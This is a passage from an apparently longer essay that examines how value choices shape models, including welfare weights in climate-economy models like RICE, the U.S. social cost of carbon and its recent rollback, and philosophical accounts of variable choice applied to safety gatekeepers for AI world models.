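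An *integrated assessment model* links a model of the economy to a simple model of the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later production. Cutting emissions (abatement) lowers consumption today and raises it in the future. A program searches for the amount of abatement in each period that maximizes total welfare. Economists usually report the result as a carbon price, the charge per tonne of carbon dioxide that would lead firms to make those cuts.

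DICE, a widely used climate-economy model, treats the world as a single region. RICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed from it, has 12 regions, each with its own population, income, abatement costs and climate damage. This division lets the model reflect that poor countries tend to suffer most from warming, but economists must then decide how much weight to give each region's welfare, a choice that a one-region model doesn't require.

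### Weighting welfare by wealth

These models assume that an extra dollar adds less to a person's welfare the richer that person is. A common choice is logarithmic utility, u(x) = log x, where x is yearly consumption. An extra dollar then adds about 1/x units of welfare, which is 1/60,000 for someone who consumes $60,000 a year and 1/3,000 for someone who consumes $3,000, or 20 times as much. Some versions of RICE assume that this benefit falls faster as consumption rises, so the dollar adds about 89 times as much for the poorer person.

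A program that maximises the plain sum of everyone's welfare will therefore move money from rich regions to poor ones, through any channel the model allows, until incomes are equal. Economists who wanted advice about carbon got a plan to redistribute the world's income. Many of them now prevent this by multiplying each region's welfare by a *Negishi weight*, named after the economist Takashi Negishi:

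weight of region i = 1 / u′(x_i)

Here u′(x_i) is the value of an extra dollar in region i. With logarithmic utility the weight equals income, so the two weights in the example are 60,000 and 3,000. An extra dollar counts for 60,000 × 1/60,000 = 1 in the rich region and 3,000 × 1/3,000 = 1 in the poor one, so moving money between them does not raise total weighted welfare. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) describes the usual procedure. Modellers run the model once without weights, trade or transfers, calculate the weights for each period from the result, and run it again with those weights.

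The weights affect abatement as well as transfers. Suppose abatement would cost someone in the rich region $100 and spare someone in the poor region $50 of damage. In the unweighted sum, the gain (50/3,000) is ten times the loss (100/60,000). With Negishi weights, the loss counts as 100 and the gain as 50, so the abatement is no longer worthwhile.

### The technical reason and the objection to it

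Negishi proved in 1960 that maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare gives the outcome of a competitive market if the weights keep everyone within their own budget. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, gives two further reasons why modellers adopted the weights. They considered large transfers between regions politically unrealistic, and they wanted the same carbon price everywhere because that cuts emissions at the lowest total monetary cost. Stanton quotes one team's fear that without the weights climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment".

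Stanton objects that the weights build existing inequality into the results, since a region's welfare counts for more the richer it is. She also finds the models inconsistent. If average income grew from $3,000 to $60,000 over several generations, a model with logarithmic utility would count a dollar of damage to those descendants as a twentieth of a dollar spent today, before any further discount for the delay. The models therefore apply the diminishing value of money between generations, which weakens the case for abatement, but not between regions, where it would favour the poor. She argues that few users know this because modellers tend to describe the weighting step as equalising "the shadow price of capital".

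Nordhaus has replied that the optimisation need not express an ethical view. In a passage that Lang quotes, he writes that if the distribution of wealth is ethically unacceptable, the optimisation is "purely algorithmic" and "has no compelling normative properties". On this reading, RICE simulates what markets would do if carbon had an efficient price. This fairly answers the accusation that Nordhaus cares more about the rich, but it doesn't justify a government in taking the resulting price as a target, because the government would then be using a simulation of markets to decide what ought to happen.

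Another defence is that climate policy should cut emissions as cheaply as possible and leave inequality to separate transfers. Lang answers that such transfers mostly don't happen. If they did, the efficient amount of abatement would change, because people's willingness to pay for abatement depends on their income. He also reports a technical fault in RICE. Its weights change from period to period, and other economists have shown that this distorts the trade-off between present and future, so the model misses the efficient outcome the weights were meant to find.

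Modellers can avoid this difficulty by forbidding transfers directly. *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, 2015) does this in a version of RICE and gives everyone's welfare equal weight. Negishi weights combine a forecast that large transfers will not happen with a value judgement that a dollar should count the same for rich and poor. The forecast belongs among the model's constraints, and a modeller who builds it in through Negishi weights also adopts the value judgement.

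### What equal weights recommend

Lang ran RICE with Negishi weights and with equal weights, ruling out transfers in both cases. The table shows the best carbon price for 2025, in 2022 dollars per tonne. The two columns use different rates of pure time preference, the discount a model applies to people's welfare merely because they live later. Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent, and the economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 per cent in a 2006 review for the British government.

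| Weights and form of the carbon price | 1.5% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights, one world price | $25 | $100 |
| Equal weights, one world price | $29 | $121 |
| Equal weights, regional prices: United States | $338 | over $410 |
| Equal weights, regional prices: China | $32 | $134 |
| Equal weights, regional prices: Africa | $5 | $23 |

If the whole world must have one carbon price, equal weights raise it by about 15 per cent, while the lower time preference roughly quadruples it. The weights therefore explain little of why economists' carbon prices are so low. They matter much more when prices can differ between regions. Rich countries then make a far larger share of the emissions cuts, and total emissions are 21 per cent lower than with Negishi weights. Polluting industries might move to regions with low carbon prices, though Lang suggests that carbon charges at borders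 or binding limits on emissions could prevent this.

Giving poor people equal weight doesn't necessarily raise the world carbon price, because the price costs them money too, and that loss also counts for more. In a simple calculation with two regions, Lang finds that equal weights lower the price by 17 per cent if warming costs the poor region half as large a share of its income as it costs the rich region. In RICE, equal weights raise the price, mainly because Africa has the highest damage and the fastest population growth. So even people who agree on the weights need evidence about damage to know whether to ask for a higher price.

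Lang also offers a voting interpretation. Suppose each region named the carbon price it wants the whole world to adopt. Under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights give the average of these prices weighted by wealth, and equal weights give roughly the average weighted by population. In an invented world, 1 billion people with incomes of $60,000 want a price of $20, and 4 billion people with incomes of $3,000 want $50. Negishi weights give a price of $25 because the rich region has five-sixths of the income, while equal weights give about $44 because the poor region has four-fifths of the people. The modeller Alan Manne, whom Stanton quotes, described his own weights in much the same way, as each region's "dollar voting rights".

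Economists who want only to measure the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, not to find the best policy, can apply *equity weights*, which count a dollar of damage more heavily when it falls on poor people. The total then depends on which region's dollars they use. If a tonne does $10 of damage in each of the example's two regions, the unweighted total is $20. With logarithmic utility, the equity-weighted total is $10 + $200 = $210 in the rich region's dollars and $0.50 + $10 = $10.50 in the poor region's dollars. Both weighted totals describe the same loss of welfare, but a rich government needs the first to compare that loss with costs to its own taxpayers. Britain used an equity-weighted figure in regulation in the early 2000s.

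Stanton would accept several remedies, including keeping the Negishi weights and explaining their effect. She thinks policymakers would learn most from results published in pairs, with and without the weights. She also suggests maximising money instead of welfare, with an explicit equity weight that policymakers can adjust, or using models that do not maximise welfare at all.

Negishi weights give opponents of the engineering view less support than they first appear to. The weights are part of the objective, which serves as a specification here, and RICE already keeps its regions separate, so anyone who can run the model can replace the weights without adding a variable, as Lang did. The remaining complaint is about disclosure, since people can't object to a weight they don't know about. A one-region model is more restrictive because it has no separate regions to weight.

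### Averages within a region

RICE's twelve regions still leave out differences in income within each region. The model treats all of Africa as one region, for example, and assumes that everyone there consumes the regional average. Dennig and colleagues divided each region's population into fifths by income and called the resulting model NICE. They also added a parameter, ξ, that sets how damage within a region varies with income. If ξ is 1, everyone loses the same share of their income. If it is 0, everyone loses the same amount of money, and if it is −1, the poor lose more money than the rich.

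Their example has two equally large groups, one with $4,000 a person and the other with $40,000. Damage of 5 per cent costs one person from each group a combined $2,200.

| Value of ξ | Loss to the poorer person | Loss to the richer person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) |
| 0 | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) |
| −1 | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) |

A model of the regional average gives the same result for all three cases, because average income falls from $22,000 to $20,900 each time. With logarithmic utility, however, the total welfare loss is nearly seven times as large in the last case as in the first.

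The best carbon price depends strongly on ξ. Dennig and colleagues kept Nordhaus's values for time preference and inequality and changed only ξ. With ξ at 1, the best price was very close to the one from the model without income groups. With ξ at −1, it rose to about the level that RICE gives under Stern's values. Who bears the damage within a region may therefore matter as much as the discount rate, which economists have debated for years. With ξ at −1, the poorest fifth of Africans would see no lasting growth in consumption even under the policy that is best in the model without income groups.

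Redistribution could in principle make up for this, but it would have to be very large. Dennig and colleagues calculate that, even with ξ at 0, every region would need to tax consumption at a flat 65 per cent and share the revenue equally among its people before the best carbon price fell to the level in the averaged model.

In a follow-up study, *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes*, Budolfson, Dennig and colleagues (2017) also varied who pays for abatement. They found that dividing regions by income hardly changes the carbon price if damage and abatement costs are both proportional to income. If abatement costs fall in equal amounts on rich and poor, greater concern about inequality lowers the price, because a lower price protects people who are poor today. A finer model therefore lets people who care about the poor find out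 what that concern implies, and the result doesn't automatically favour environmentalists.

The averaged model fails the three-question test. It gives the same total damage for each region as NICE but can give a very different carbon price, and no objective written in terms of regional averages can recover the income groups. An engineer may object that NICE requires a value for ξ, which hardly anyone has measured. Dennig and colleagues mention one estimate, 0.4, for damage from tropical storms, and they think the true value is probably below 1. If 0.4 were typical, the carbon price would rise by less than it does in their most striking result.

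But a modeller who leaves ξ out is still in effect assuming that damage is proportional to income, because the averaged model gives nearly the same price as NICE with ξ at 1. The limited evidence counts against this assumption. Some of the dispute is therefore factual, and better data would help. Dividing regions into countries would also improve the models. Under one set of assumptions, *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* finds that the poorest countries lose more than 20 per cent of their output even when the world cooperates to keep warming below 2 °C. A regional average would blend those losses with the smaller ones of richer neighbours.

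### The social cost of carbon and its boundary

American regulators have used models of this family to put a price on emissions when they judge new rules. The *social cost of carbon* is the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does, in dollars, added up over future years:

SCC = Σ_t (extra damage in year t) / (1 + r)^t

If a rule would cut emissions at a cost of $30 a tonne, and the social cost of carbon is $50 a tonne, the benefits exceed the costs. The social cost of carbon depends heavily on the discount rate, which covers both time preference and the expectation that people will be richer later. Damage worth $1,000 in 100 years counts as $138 today at a rate of 2 per cent, $52 at 3 per cent and about $1 at 7 per cent. The social cost of carbon also depends on whose damage is counted.

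Successive administrations have chosen differently on both points. Global ELR's *EPA releases updated elevated estimates for the social cost of greenhouse gases* (2024) gives the earlier figures and the central estimate that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in December 2023. Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the agency's results at each of its three discount rates. Common Dreams' opinion piece *Is the life of a poor person worth less* criticizes the first Trump administration for leaving out damage in other countries.

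| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Trump administration | United States | 7% | 1 |
| First Trump administration | United States | 3% | 7 |
| Biden administration, interim (2021) | World | 3% | 51 |
| EPA (2023) | World | 2.5% | 120 |
| EPA (2023) | World | 2% | 190 |
| EPA (2023) | World | 1.5% | 340 |

At a 3 per cent discount rate, counting the whole world gives an estimate of $51, and counting only the United States gives $7. The choice of boundary changes the estimate about sevenfold, though this comparison is rough because the two figures may be in different years' dollars. Lowering the discount rate from 7 to 3 per cent changes the American-only estimate by about the same factor.

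The $51 estimate and the later $190 estimate both cover the whole world, so the boundary does not explain the increase. A lower discount rate and newer science each explain part of it. If Americans bore the same share of the damage in the 2023 estimate as in the older ones, roughly a seventh, an American-only figure at a 2 per cent discount rate would be about $26. Comparing $7 with $190 mixes differences in boundary, discount rate and science.

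Evidence can settle some of the argument about discounting. Resources for the Future's *Updated estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases* supported lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 per cent, partly because market interest rates had changed since the government calculated the old rate in 2003. But interest rates can't settle whether a flood in Bangladesh should count in an American regulation, which is the same kind of question as who belongs to the set V in Dalrymple's harm formula.

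The case for a national boundary rests on accountability. American agencies act for Americans, who pay for American rules through their bills and taxes. A cost-benefit analysis that weighs domestic costs against foreign benefits could justify a rule that leaves the country worse off, and voters may reasonably want foreign aid to come from a budget that Congress votes on.

Supporters of counting worldwide damage can appeal partly to self-interest. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each tonne emitted anywhere does $5 of damage to every one of them and costs $20 to avoid. A country that counts only its own damage will not pay $20 to save $5. But if all ten avoid a tonne, each pays $20 and is spared $50. Lang makes the related point that a region choosing one carbon price for the whole world would set it above its own damage per tonne, because the price would make other regions cut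 their emissions too. Unlike the moral argument, which rests on the harm that American emissions do to foreigners, this argument depends on whether other countries would respond, which is uncertain.

Coarse regional detail can hinder nationalists as well as advocates for the poor. A model that reports damage country by country would serve both sides, since each could add up the damage in the countries it thinks should count. A single total doesn't allow this, because a national one omits the rest of the world and a worldwide one doesn't show the American share. Dennig and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that none of the three models behind the American government's estimates divided the world more finely than continental regions, and that DICE did not divide it at all. Anyone who wanted a national figure from DICE had to get the American share from outside the model.

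### The state of American policy

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Unleashing American Energy* (2025). It disbanded the interagency group that had set the government's estimates of the social cost of carbon and withdrew the group's guidance, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *President Trump Prioritizes Fossil Fuel Development and Rolls Back Climate Action*. It also directed the EPA to issue guidance within 60 days and to consider dropping the social cost of carbon from permits and regulations.

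The White House went further on 5 May 2025, when Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the office that reviews federal regulations, wrote in a memo that the government would no longer keep a uniform estimate of the social cost of carbon. Telegraph India's *Carbon ostrich of climate change economics* reports that agencies were to leave out the economic damage from climate change except where it was "plainly required" by law. Clark argued that the calculation involved too many uncertainties, including whether human emissions are changing the climate. The climate scientist Robert Kopp replied that the policy in effect treats that cost as zero.

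Kopp's objection is strong, and it doesn't depend on any view about foreigners or future generations. Uncertainty is a reason to use a range, and zero is outside every range in the table, including the one from Trump's first term. Leaving out the damage is like leaving out the arrow from power cuts to hospital admissions, because an agency can then find that a rule has costs and no climate benefits, whatever happens to the climate. The evidence counts against this omission, so the first question of the three-question test is enough to reject it, without resolving any dispute about values. The choice between $7 and $51, by contrast, is largely a dispute about whose losses matter.

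In September 2026, the EPA repealed its limits on greenhouse gas emissions from fossil-fuel power plants and proposed to rescind all its remaining greenhouse gas standards for them, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EPA repeals pollution limits on fossil fuel power plants* (2026). Scripps News' *EPA eliminates rule that limits planet-warming greenhouse gas emissions from power plants* reports that the agency said the repeal would save the industry more than $300 billion. The government no longer maintains a standard figure for climate damage to compare with that sum. Environmental groups plan to challenge the repeal in court.

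## Whether a fixed goal makes the choice of variables objective

People who disagree about whether an estimate of climate damage should count only damage within the United States can each defend their choice by saying what they want the estimate for. Engineers can use the same reasoning to defend neutrality in general. They can argue that people may disagree morally about a model's purpose, but once they have settled it, finding the variables that serve it is a technical task. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether that is true.

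### Variables as means to an end

The philosopher James Woodward defended a version of this view in 2016. He treats variables as means to the ends of an inquiry. A barometer reading falls before a storm, so someone who only wants to predict storms should include it. But someone who wants to know what causes storms should not treat the reading as a cause, because pushing the needle down does not bring rain. The weather determines whether each choice serves its purpose, regardless of what either person prefers.

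Woodward concentrates on causal explanation. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists his seven criteria. In plainer words, modellers should look for variables that:

1. give a clear answer to the question of what would happen if someone changed them
2. have unambiguous effects on other variables of interest
3. can change independently of the other variables
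4. satisfy the causal Markov condition, which means that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its own effects can tell us more about it
5. have causal relationships that are as close to deterministic as possible
6. have causal relationships that stay the same when background conditions change
7. produce a causal diagram that accurately shows what depends on what

None of the criteria mentions a moral value, and they rule out some bad variables. Total cholesterol fails the second criterion, because raising it can help or harm the heart. Body weight does not clearly meet the first. A woman can lose 20 kilograms by dieting, exercising or falling ill, and the effect on her health depends on how she loses it.

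Which variable meets the second criterion depends on what the modeller counts as "of interest". Suppose that in the two-district city, 10 megawatt-hours of unserved energy put four people in hospital if the cut falls on North and one if it falls on South. A modeller studying the grid's frequency can use the citywide total, because a cut in either district relieves the grid equally. For a modeller studying hospital admissions, the same total is as bad a variable as total cholesterol, since 10 megawatt-hours could mean one admission or four. Woodward could fairly reply that the two modellers are studying different things and that there is a fact about which variable serves each of them, but somebody still has to decide that admissions are of interest, and the criteria do not help with that.

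### The variables that modellers can get

Rice considers Woodward's criteria too narrow, because many models have aims other than causal explanation. Rice thinks modellers do and should choose variables mainly according to whether they can build a workable model from the measurements, data, theories and mathematical techniques they have. Modellers may prefer certain variables for other reasons, but they usually have to choose among those these limits allow. Rice calls this the "tyranny of availability".

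This partly supports the engineers, because it explains many choices without attributing a moral view to anyone. Laboratories estimated kidney function from creatinine because few of them ran the cystatin C test. Developers could easily predict spending because insurance claims already contained costs.

But which data are available often depends on what someone had a reason to record. An insurer has complete records of what patients cost because it pays their bills, and it has no similar reason to record how much pain they are in. A model built from those records reflects the insurer's interests even if the modeller does not share them. Lack of data may excuse modellers who leave out pain, but it doesn't make the omission acceptable to a patient who wants a rule about pain.

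Rice concludes that modellers should infer only that the variables in a successful model are the best of those available, not that they are the most natural or the best for understanding the world. If safety engineers adopted this cautious conclusion, a gatekeeper's approval would mean that an action is safe as far as anyone can tell from the available variables.

### Would other minds choose the same categories?

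A more ambitious defence of neutrality is that the world itself makes some categories better than others. Rice discusses a limited version of this defence by the philosopher Robert Batterman. Batterman uses a theorem in physics to argue that, for materials made of many particles, some quantities at scales between the atom and the whole object are natural kinds. Rice replies that many sciences have no such theorem.

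John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes the much broader claim that many different minds, human or artificial, would settle on roughly the same categories. His reason for this *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that only certain summaries of a system's details carry information about distant parts of the world. If he is right, an AI and its auditors could share many of their categories without anyone imposing them.

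Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have proved results about when two modellers' variables must match. The grid's frequency can illustrate a simple case. Let X₁ be a meter reading in North and X₂ a reading in South, and suppose that either reading is enough to work out the frequency, Λ. A second modeller has never heard of frequency but has a variable Γ that fully explains why the readings agree. This means that once we know Γ, one reading tells us nothing more about the other. Then Γ must contain the frequency:

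if Λ = f(X₁) = g(X₂), and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Γ, then Λ = h(Γ)

To see why, suppose that Γ left two frequencies possible. We could then learn from the reading in North which was the real one, and so learn something new about the reading in South, which contradicts the assumption. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions and the conclusion hold approximately.

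The theorem applies to quantities that leave traces in several places. Nobody can work out from a meter in South how much energy North went without, so the theorem does not require anyone to model it. The result also depends on which observations the two modellers are trying to explain. If a ward records what patients say about their pain at the beginning and end of each shift, lasting pain leaves two traces and may qualify as a natural category, but without either record it leaves none.

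Outside mathematics, the evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive at best. Neural networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, but many of them learn from text and pictures made by people, so they may be picking up human categories rather than ones that any mind would find. Even if the hypothesis is true, it is about the concepts a mind has, and a safety model contains only some of its builders' concepts. For example, the ward model left out pain, although its modellers knew what pain was.

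### How the choice of variables changes the cause

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, partly agree with the engineering view. They write that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of changing them. But they consider the choice of variables partly subjective, and that choice can affect which events count as causes.

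In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. A simple model has three variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT) and the bottle shatters (BS). It needs one equation:

BS = max(ST, BT)

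Halpern and Hitchcock's definition of a cause lets us ask whether the outcome would have depended on the event in other circumstances. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if Suzy threw, so her throw is a cause. The two throws play the same role in the equation, so Billy's throw is a cause too.

A second model adds variables for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle (SH) and whether Billy's rock hits it while it is still intact (BH):

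- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Suzy's throw is still a cause, but Billy's is not. If we imagine that Suzy did not throw, whether the bottle shatters seems to depend on Billy. But the definition also requires the bottle to shatter in this imagined case when we set variables on the path from his throw back to their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit an intact bottle, so BH is 0. With ST and BH both at 0, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw fails the test.

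An engineer can reply that the second model is simply better, because it represents a fact that a camera could have recorded. Halpern and Hitchcock criticise the first model for failing to distinguish this case from one in which both rocks hit at once. They also give rules for rejecting bad models. For example, a model should not have separate variables for whether Martha says hello and whether she says it loudly, because nobody could make her say hello loudly without making her say hello. But they expect that such considerations "will not usually suffice to single out one choice of variables".

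Another of their examples is harder for the engineer. A railway worker throws a switch that sends a train down the left track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin before the station, and the train arrives on time. If the model has variables only for the switch and the arrival, throwing the switch does not count as a cause of the arrival, because the train would have arrived either way. If the model also has a variable for whether the right track is blocked, throwing the switch can count as a cause, because the train would have needed the left track if the right one had been blocked. The right track was in fact clear, which is consistent with both models, so camera footage would not help us choose between them.

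Halpern and Hitchcock deal with such cases by ranking possibilities from normal to abnormal and ignoring any that are less normal than what actually happened. If a blocked track is abnormal enough, the switch is no longer a cause. But "normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality requires or what an institution's rules require. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and none treats a certain patient, who stays ill. All 100 omissions have the same role in the equations, but under the ranking one doctor's omission is the cause because the hospital had assigned the patient to her.

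Many safety specifications do not need verdicts of this kind. For example, a limit on the probability that residents end up in hospital requires only predictions, which Halpern and Hitchcock regard as objective once the variables are fixed. The verdicts matter when a specification refers to harm that the AI *caused*, as it does under the definition of harm that Dalrymple and colleagues borrowed. That definition relies on the same idea of holding variables at their actual values.

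### Tigers, sturgeon and statements about species

Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, argues that values can affect whether an ordinary scientific statement is true. The first premise is that the truth of scientific statements depends on a choice of ontology, meaning the kinds of things a science recognises. The second is that this choice often depends on *non-epistemic* values, which are social, moral or political, rather than on values such as accuracy and explanatory power alone. The third is that if both are true, we should give up the ideal of a science free of non-epistemic values.

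Suppose a zoo has Bengal and Sumatran tigers. Many biologists put two populations in the same species if they can produce fertile offspring of both sexes together. Bengal and Sumatran tigers can, so on this definition the zoo has one species. Other biologists define a species as the smallest distinguishable group with a shared pattern of ancestry, so on their definition the zoo has two. Ludwig argues that both definitions can pick out real groups, and that biologists choose between them according to what they want to explain. The breeding definition became popular partly because it separated similar-looking mosquitoes and so explained where malaria occurred in Europe. This success seems important because people care about malaria.

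The stakes are sometimes more direct, as with the Alabama sturgeon, a critically endangered fish found only in a small part of the lower Alabama River. Recognising it as a separate species would put it on the Endangered Species List and require conservation measures, which an industrial group along the river opposed. The dispute over its status lasted until a lawsuit in 2000 led to its protection.

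Ludwig accepts that a biologist can sometimes leave her values out by saying "one species by the first definition, two by the second", but points out that researchers often need a definition before they can collect any data. Early research on domestic violence, for example, concentrated on white middle-class heterosexual families, and its definitions missed much of what African American women experienced. Researchers cannot make up for data they never collected by qualifying their conclusions afterwards.

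The zoo example supports a weaker conclusion than Ludwig's. Once a biologist says which definition of "species" she is using, her values have no effect on how many species the zoo has. The choice of definition matters when a law or a safety specification uses the word without defining it and someone has to apply it. A river model that tracks each population of fish separately can be used with either definition. A model that merges the Alabama sturgeon with a close relative can't be used with a definition that separates them, so a rule against driving any species extinct might permit the loss of every Alabama sturgeon.

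### The best of a bad lot

Philosophers have proposed objective guides for choosing among causal variables. *Proportionality* recommends the level of detail that best fits the effect in question, and *causal economy* recommends the variables that make a causal relationship most stable for the least added detail. In the workshop abstract *Variable Values*, the philosopher Marina DiMarco objects that both guides only compare the candidates that researchers already have in mind, so the best of them may still be a poor choice. She argues that this leaves a role for non-epistemic values and that the guides obscure this role. Her example is the use of sex as a biological variable to explain patterns in COVID-19 deaths.

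Such a contest could go wrong. Suppose that 10 per cent of infected people with damaged lungs die, compared with 2 per cent of other infected people, and that sex makes no further difference. If half of infected men and a quarter of infected women have damaged lungs, 6 per cent of the men and 4 per cent of the women die. Sex therefore predicts death better than eye colour does. A health service that relied on this result might give men priority for a scarce treatment, and so put men with healthy lungs ahead of women with damaged lungs, whose risk of death is five times as high.

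Lung damage predicts deaths better than sex does in this example, so researchers who compared the two variables would reject sex on the evidence. To that extent the engineering view is right. But somebody first has to suspect that lung damage matters and record it, and what researchers suspect depends partly on whose lives they know about. Values therefore influence which variables researchers consider more than how they choose among them.

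### When the aim fixes the variables

Woodward's aims, such as explanation and prediction, are cognitive. A safety model instead aims to prevent harm, and choosing variables for that purpose requires some idea of what harm is. Making the aim precise enough to select the variables may therefore require answering a moral question first.

Engineers can accept this and reply, as they did about the power grid, that the value is in the aim and the modellers only work out what the aim requires. Many philosophers make a similar distinction. In *Sisyphean science*, Menon and Stegenga (2023) treat the values that shape a research question as external to scientific reasoning, and object only to values that affect the step from evidence to conclusion.

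How well this defence works depends on how the aim is written. The table gives three aims that a city might set for the people who model its power grid.

| Aim | What the model must contain | What the modellers still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the city safe during power shortages | Nothing definite | Which dangers matter, and to whom |
| Prevent power cuts from injuring residents | Residents and injuries | Whether illness counts, and which injuries are worse |
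| Cause fewer than ten extra hospital admissions a year, and give neither district more than 60 per cent of the unserved energy | Admissions, an arrow to them from power cuts, and unserved energy by district | Mostly technical details |

The third aim is precise enough for the engineers' defence to work, but the first is so vague that a modeller has to make moral decisions, whether or not she notices. A city could test an aim by giving it to two competent teams with different politics and asking each to build a model separately. If the models differ on whether an action is acceptable, and no evidence could settle the difference, the aim is too vague.

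The third aim works because it already names the variables. Whoever wrote it had to decide that admissions and districts matter, which settled most of what the model would include. The engineers' defence therefore succeeds by moving the choice of variables to the people who set the aim. It does not support building the model before anyone has settled the aim.

Some aims are also easier to specify completely than others. A short list of variables covers most of what aircraft collision avoidance is for, but "prevent harm" includes harms that nobody has thought of yet. A city could add to the third aim every year and still leave out the harm that its next controller causes. The engineers' defence works for the rules on the list but not for harms that the list omits.

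Even a precise aim can require data that nobody has. Suppose the hospitals record every admission but not whether a power cut led to it. The modellers would have to estimate the number of extra admissions, and someone must decide how much error is tolerable. An underestimate leaves patients at risk, while an overestimate may make the city pay for backup power it does not need. The aim would also have to specify how to balance these errors, which few aims do.

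### Acting as if science should be value-free

Menon and Stegenga offer engineers a more modest ideal. They argue that scientists should "act as if science should be value-free", though they grant that science may never be free of non-epistemic values and that a completely value-free science might not even be desirable. They compare this to looking for treasure in a desert where the only landmark is a distant red rock. Nobody can reach the rock, because a crevasse surrounds it, and nobody would want to, because it is covered in snakes. But if the treasure lies at the nearest reachable point to the rock, the best way to find it is to walk towards the rock.

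The ideal tells scientists to remove *bifurcation points*, steps in an argument where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. Scientists can collect more evidence until both sides agree, report a probability and let policymakers decide whether it is high enough, or state conditional conclusions, one for each set of values. Menon and Stegenga expect this to make science more reliable, more trusted and fairer as a basis for policy. They accept that cost, research ethics and the need for usable advice limit how closely scientists can follow the ideal.

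This ideal is hard to apply to a model's vocabulary, because Menon and Stegenga count only contradictions as bifurcation points. In their example, one researcher measures absolute poverty and another measures relative poverty, and the results conflict only if both claim to measure poverty itself. Similarly, a model that tracks unserved energy for the whole city does not contradict one that tracks it by district, since it just doesn't represent districts. The two models conflict when each feeds a gatekeeper that declares an action "safe". The remedy would be for the gatekeeper using the citywide model to declare only that total unserved energy is within its limit. That would be more honest, but the gatekeeper must still either allow the action or block it, and it cannot do so conditionally.

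Brown, in *For Values in Science*, answers that scientists cannot follow the ideal without using the values it excludes. Removing the influence of values takes time and money and can make advice less useful, so scientists have to judge in each case whether it is worth doing. That judgement depends on non-epistemic values, and nobody can make it in advance for every case. Menon and Stegenga anticipate this objection and treat such judgements as limits on an inquiry, like a budget, which do not affect what scientists may conclude from the evidence they obtain.

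Brown also defends the argument from inductive risk, which holds that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. If an error could hurt people, scientists must judge how bad that would be in order to decide how much evidence is enough. Reporting a probability does not avoid the problem, because the probability is uncertain and depends on many earlier judgements.

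Suppose a clerk reviews a year's hospital records and finds eight admissions that a power cut clearly caused and five doubtful ones. The controller passes if there are fewer than ten such admissions, so it passes with eight and fails with thirteen. The clerk can report "between eight and thirteen" and leave the decision to a regulator. This works for one number, but a model of a whole city may depend on thousands of such classifications, and no regulator could review them all. Whoever writes the rule for doubtful cases decides how to divide the risk of error between patients and everyone who pays for electricity.

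Brown seems right that value judgements will remain, and Menon and Stegenga hardly disagree when it comes to a model's vocabulary, since they place the decision about what evidence to collect outside their ideal. The ideal is still useful to modellers as a habit. A team looking for bifurcation points would ask whether a doctor who puts survival first and a patient who puts comfort first would reach different verdicts from the same ward model. The team would then find that leaving out pain matters, but it could not use the ideal to decide whether including pain is worth the extra computing.

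### Checking safety under several vocabularies

One possible repair is to build several models with different variables and allow an action only if it is safe in all of them. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a related test for causal claims, in which a modeller keeps adding variables and checks whether the verdict changes. If the verdict stops changing after a certain point, that is a strong reason to accept the model reached there. If it keeps switching between yes and no, a lawyer could fairly attack any single model in the series. Halpern and Hitchcock say that nobody has yet worked out the full mathematical conditions under which verdicts remain stable.

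A gatekeeper that checked each action against several models would catch some of the flaws in any single one. If one model ranks blindness as worse than losing a hand and another ranks them the other way round, an action that passes in both is approved whichever ranking is used. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues would need extending to allow this, because its world models all share one set of states. Someone would also have to translate each rule into each model's vocabulary, and a translation can change what the rule means. For example, a limit on each district's share of power cuts has no equivalent in the citywide model and several possible equivalents in a model of individual households.

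Requiring all five models to approve an action also blocks some safe actions. If each model wrongly blocks 10 per cent of them, and the errors are independent, together the models block about 41 per cent. The city might then require approval from only four models, but it could then take an action blocked only by the one model that includes the hospital patients.

Researchers also cannot check every vocabulary, since, as Ludwig notes, they always have to choose a subset of the possible definitions. DiMarco's objection applies to that subset, because five models that all omit pain will agree about a patient in pain. Adding models also does not help people who object to drawing a distinction at all, as opponents of the race term in the kidney equations did.

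### A right to demand new variables

Another fix would be to let the people who write specifications demand variables. If a citizens' panel wanted a rule about pain, the modellers would have to add a variable for pain or explain publicly why they could not. This would remove much of the unfairness of building the model first, because the panel would no longer depend on the modellers' goodwill. ARIA's teams on public deliberation could try this.

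Rice's tyranny of availability would still apply, because the panel can demand a variable but may have to wait years for the data. Someone must decide what the AI may do in the meantime. Blocking the AI until the data arrive is safest for the patient in pain, but may be worse for patients it would have kept alive.

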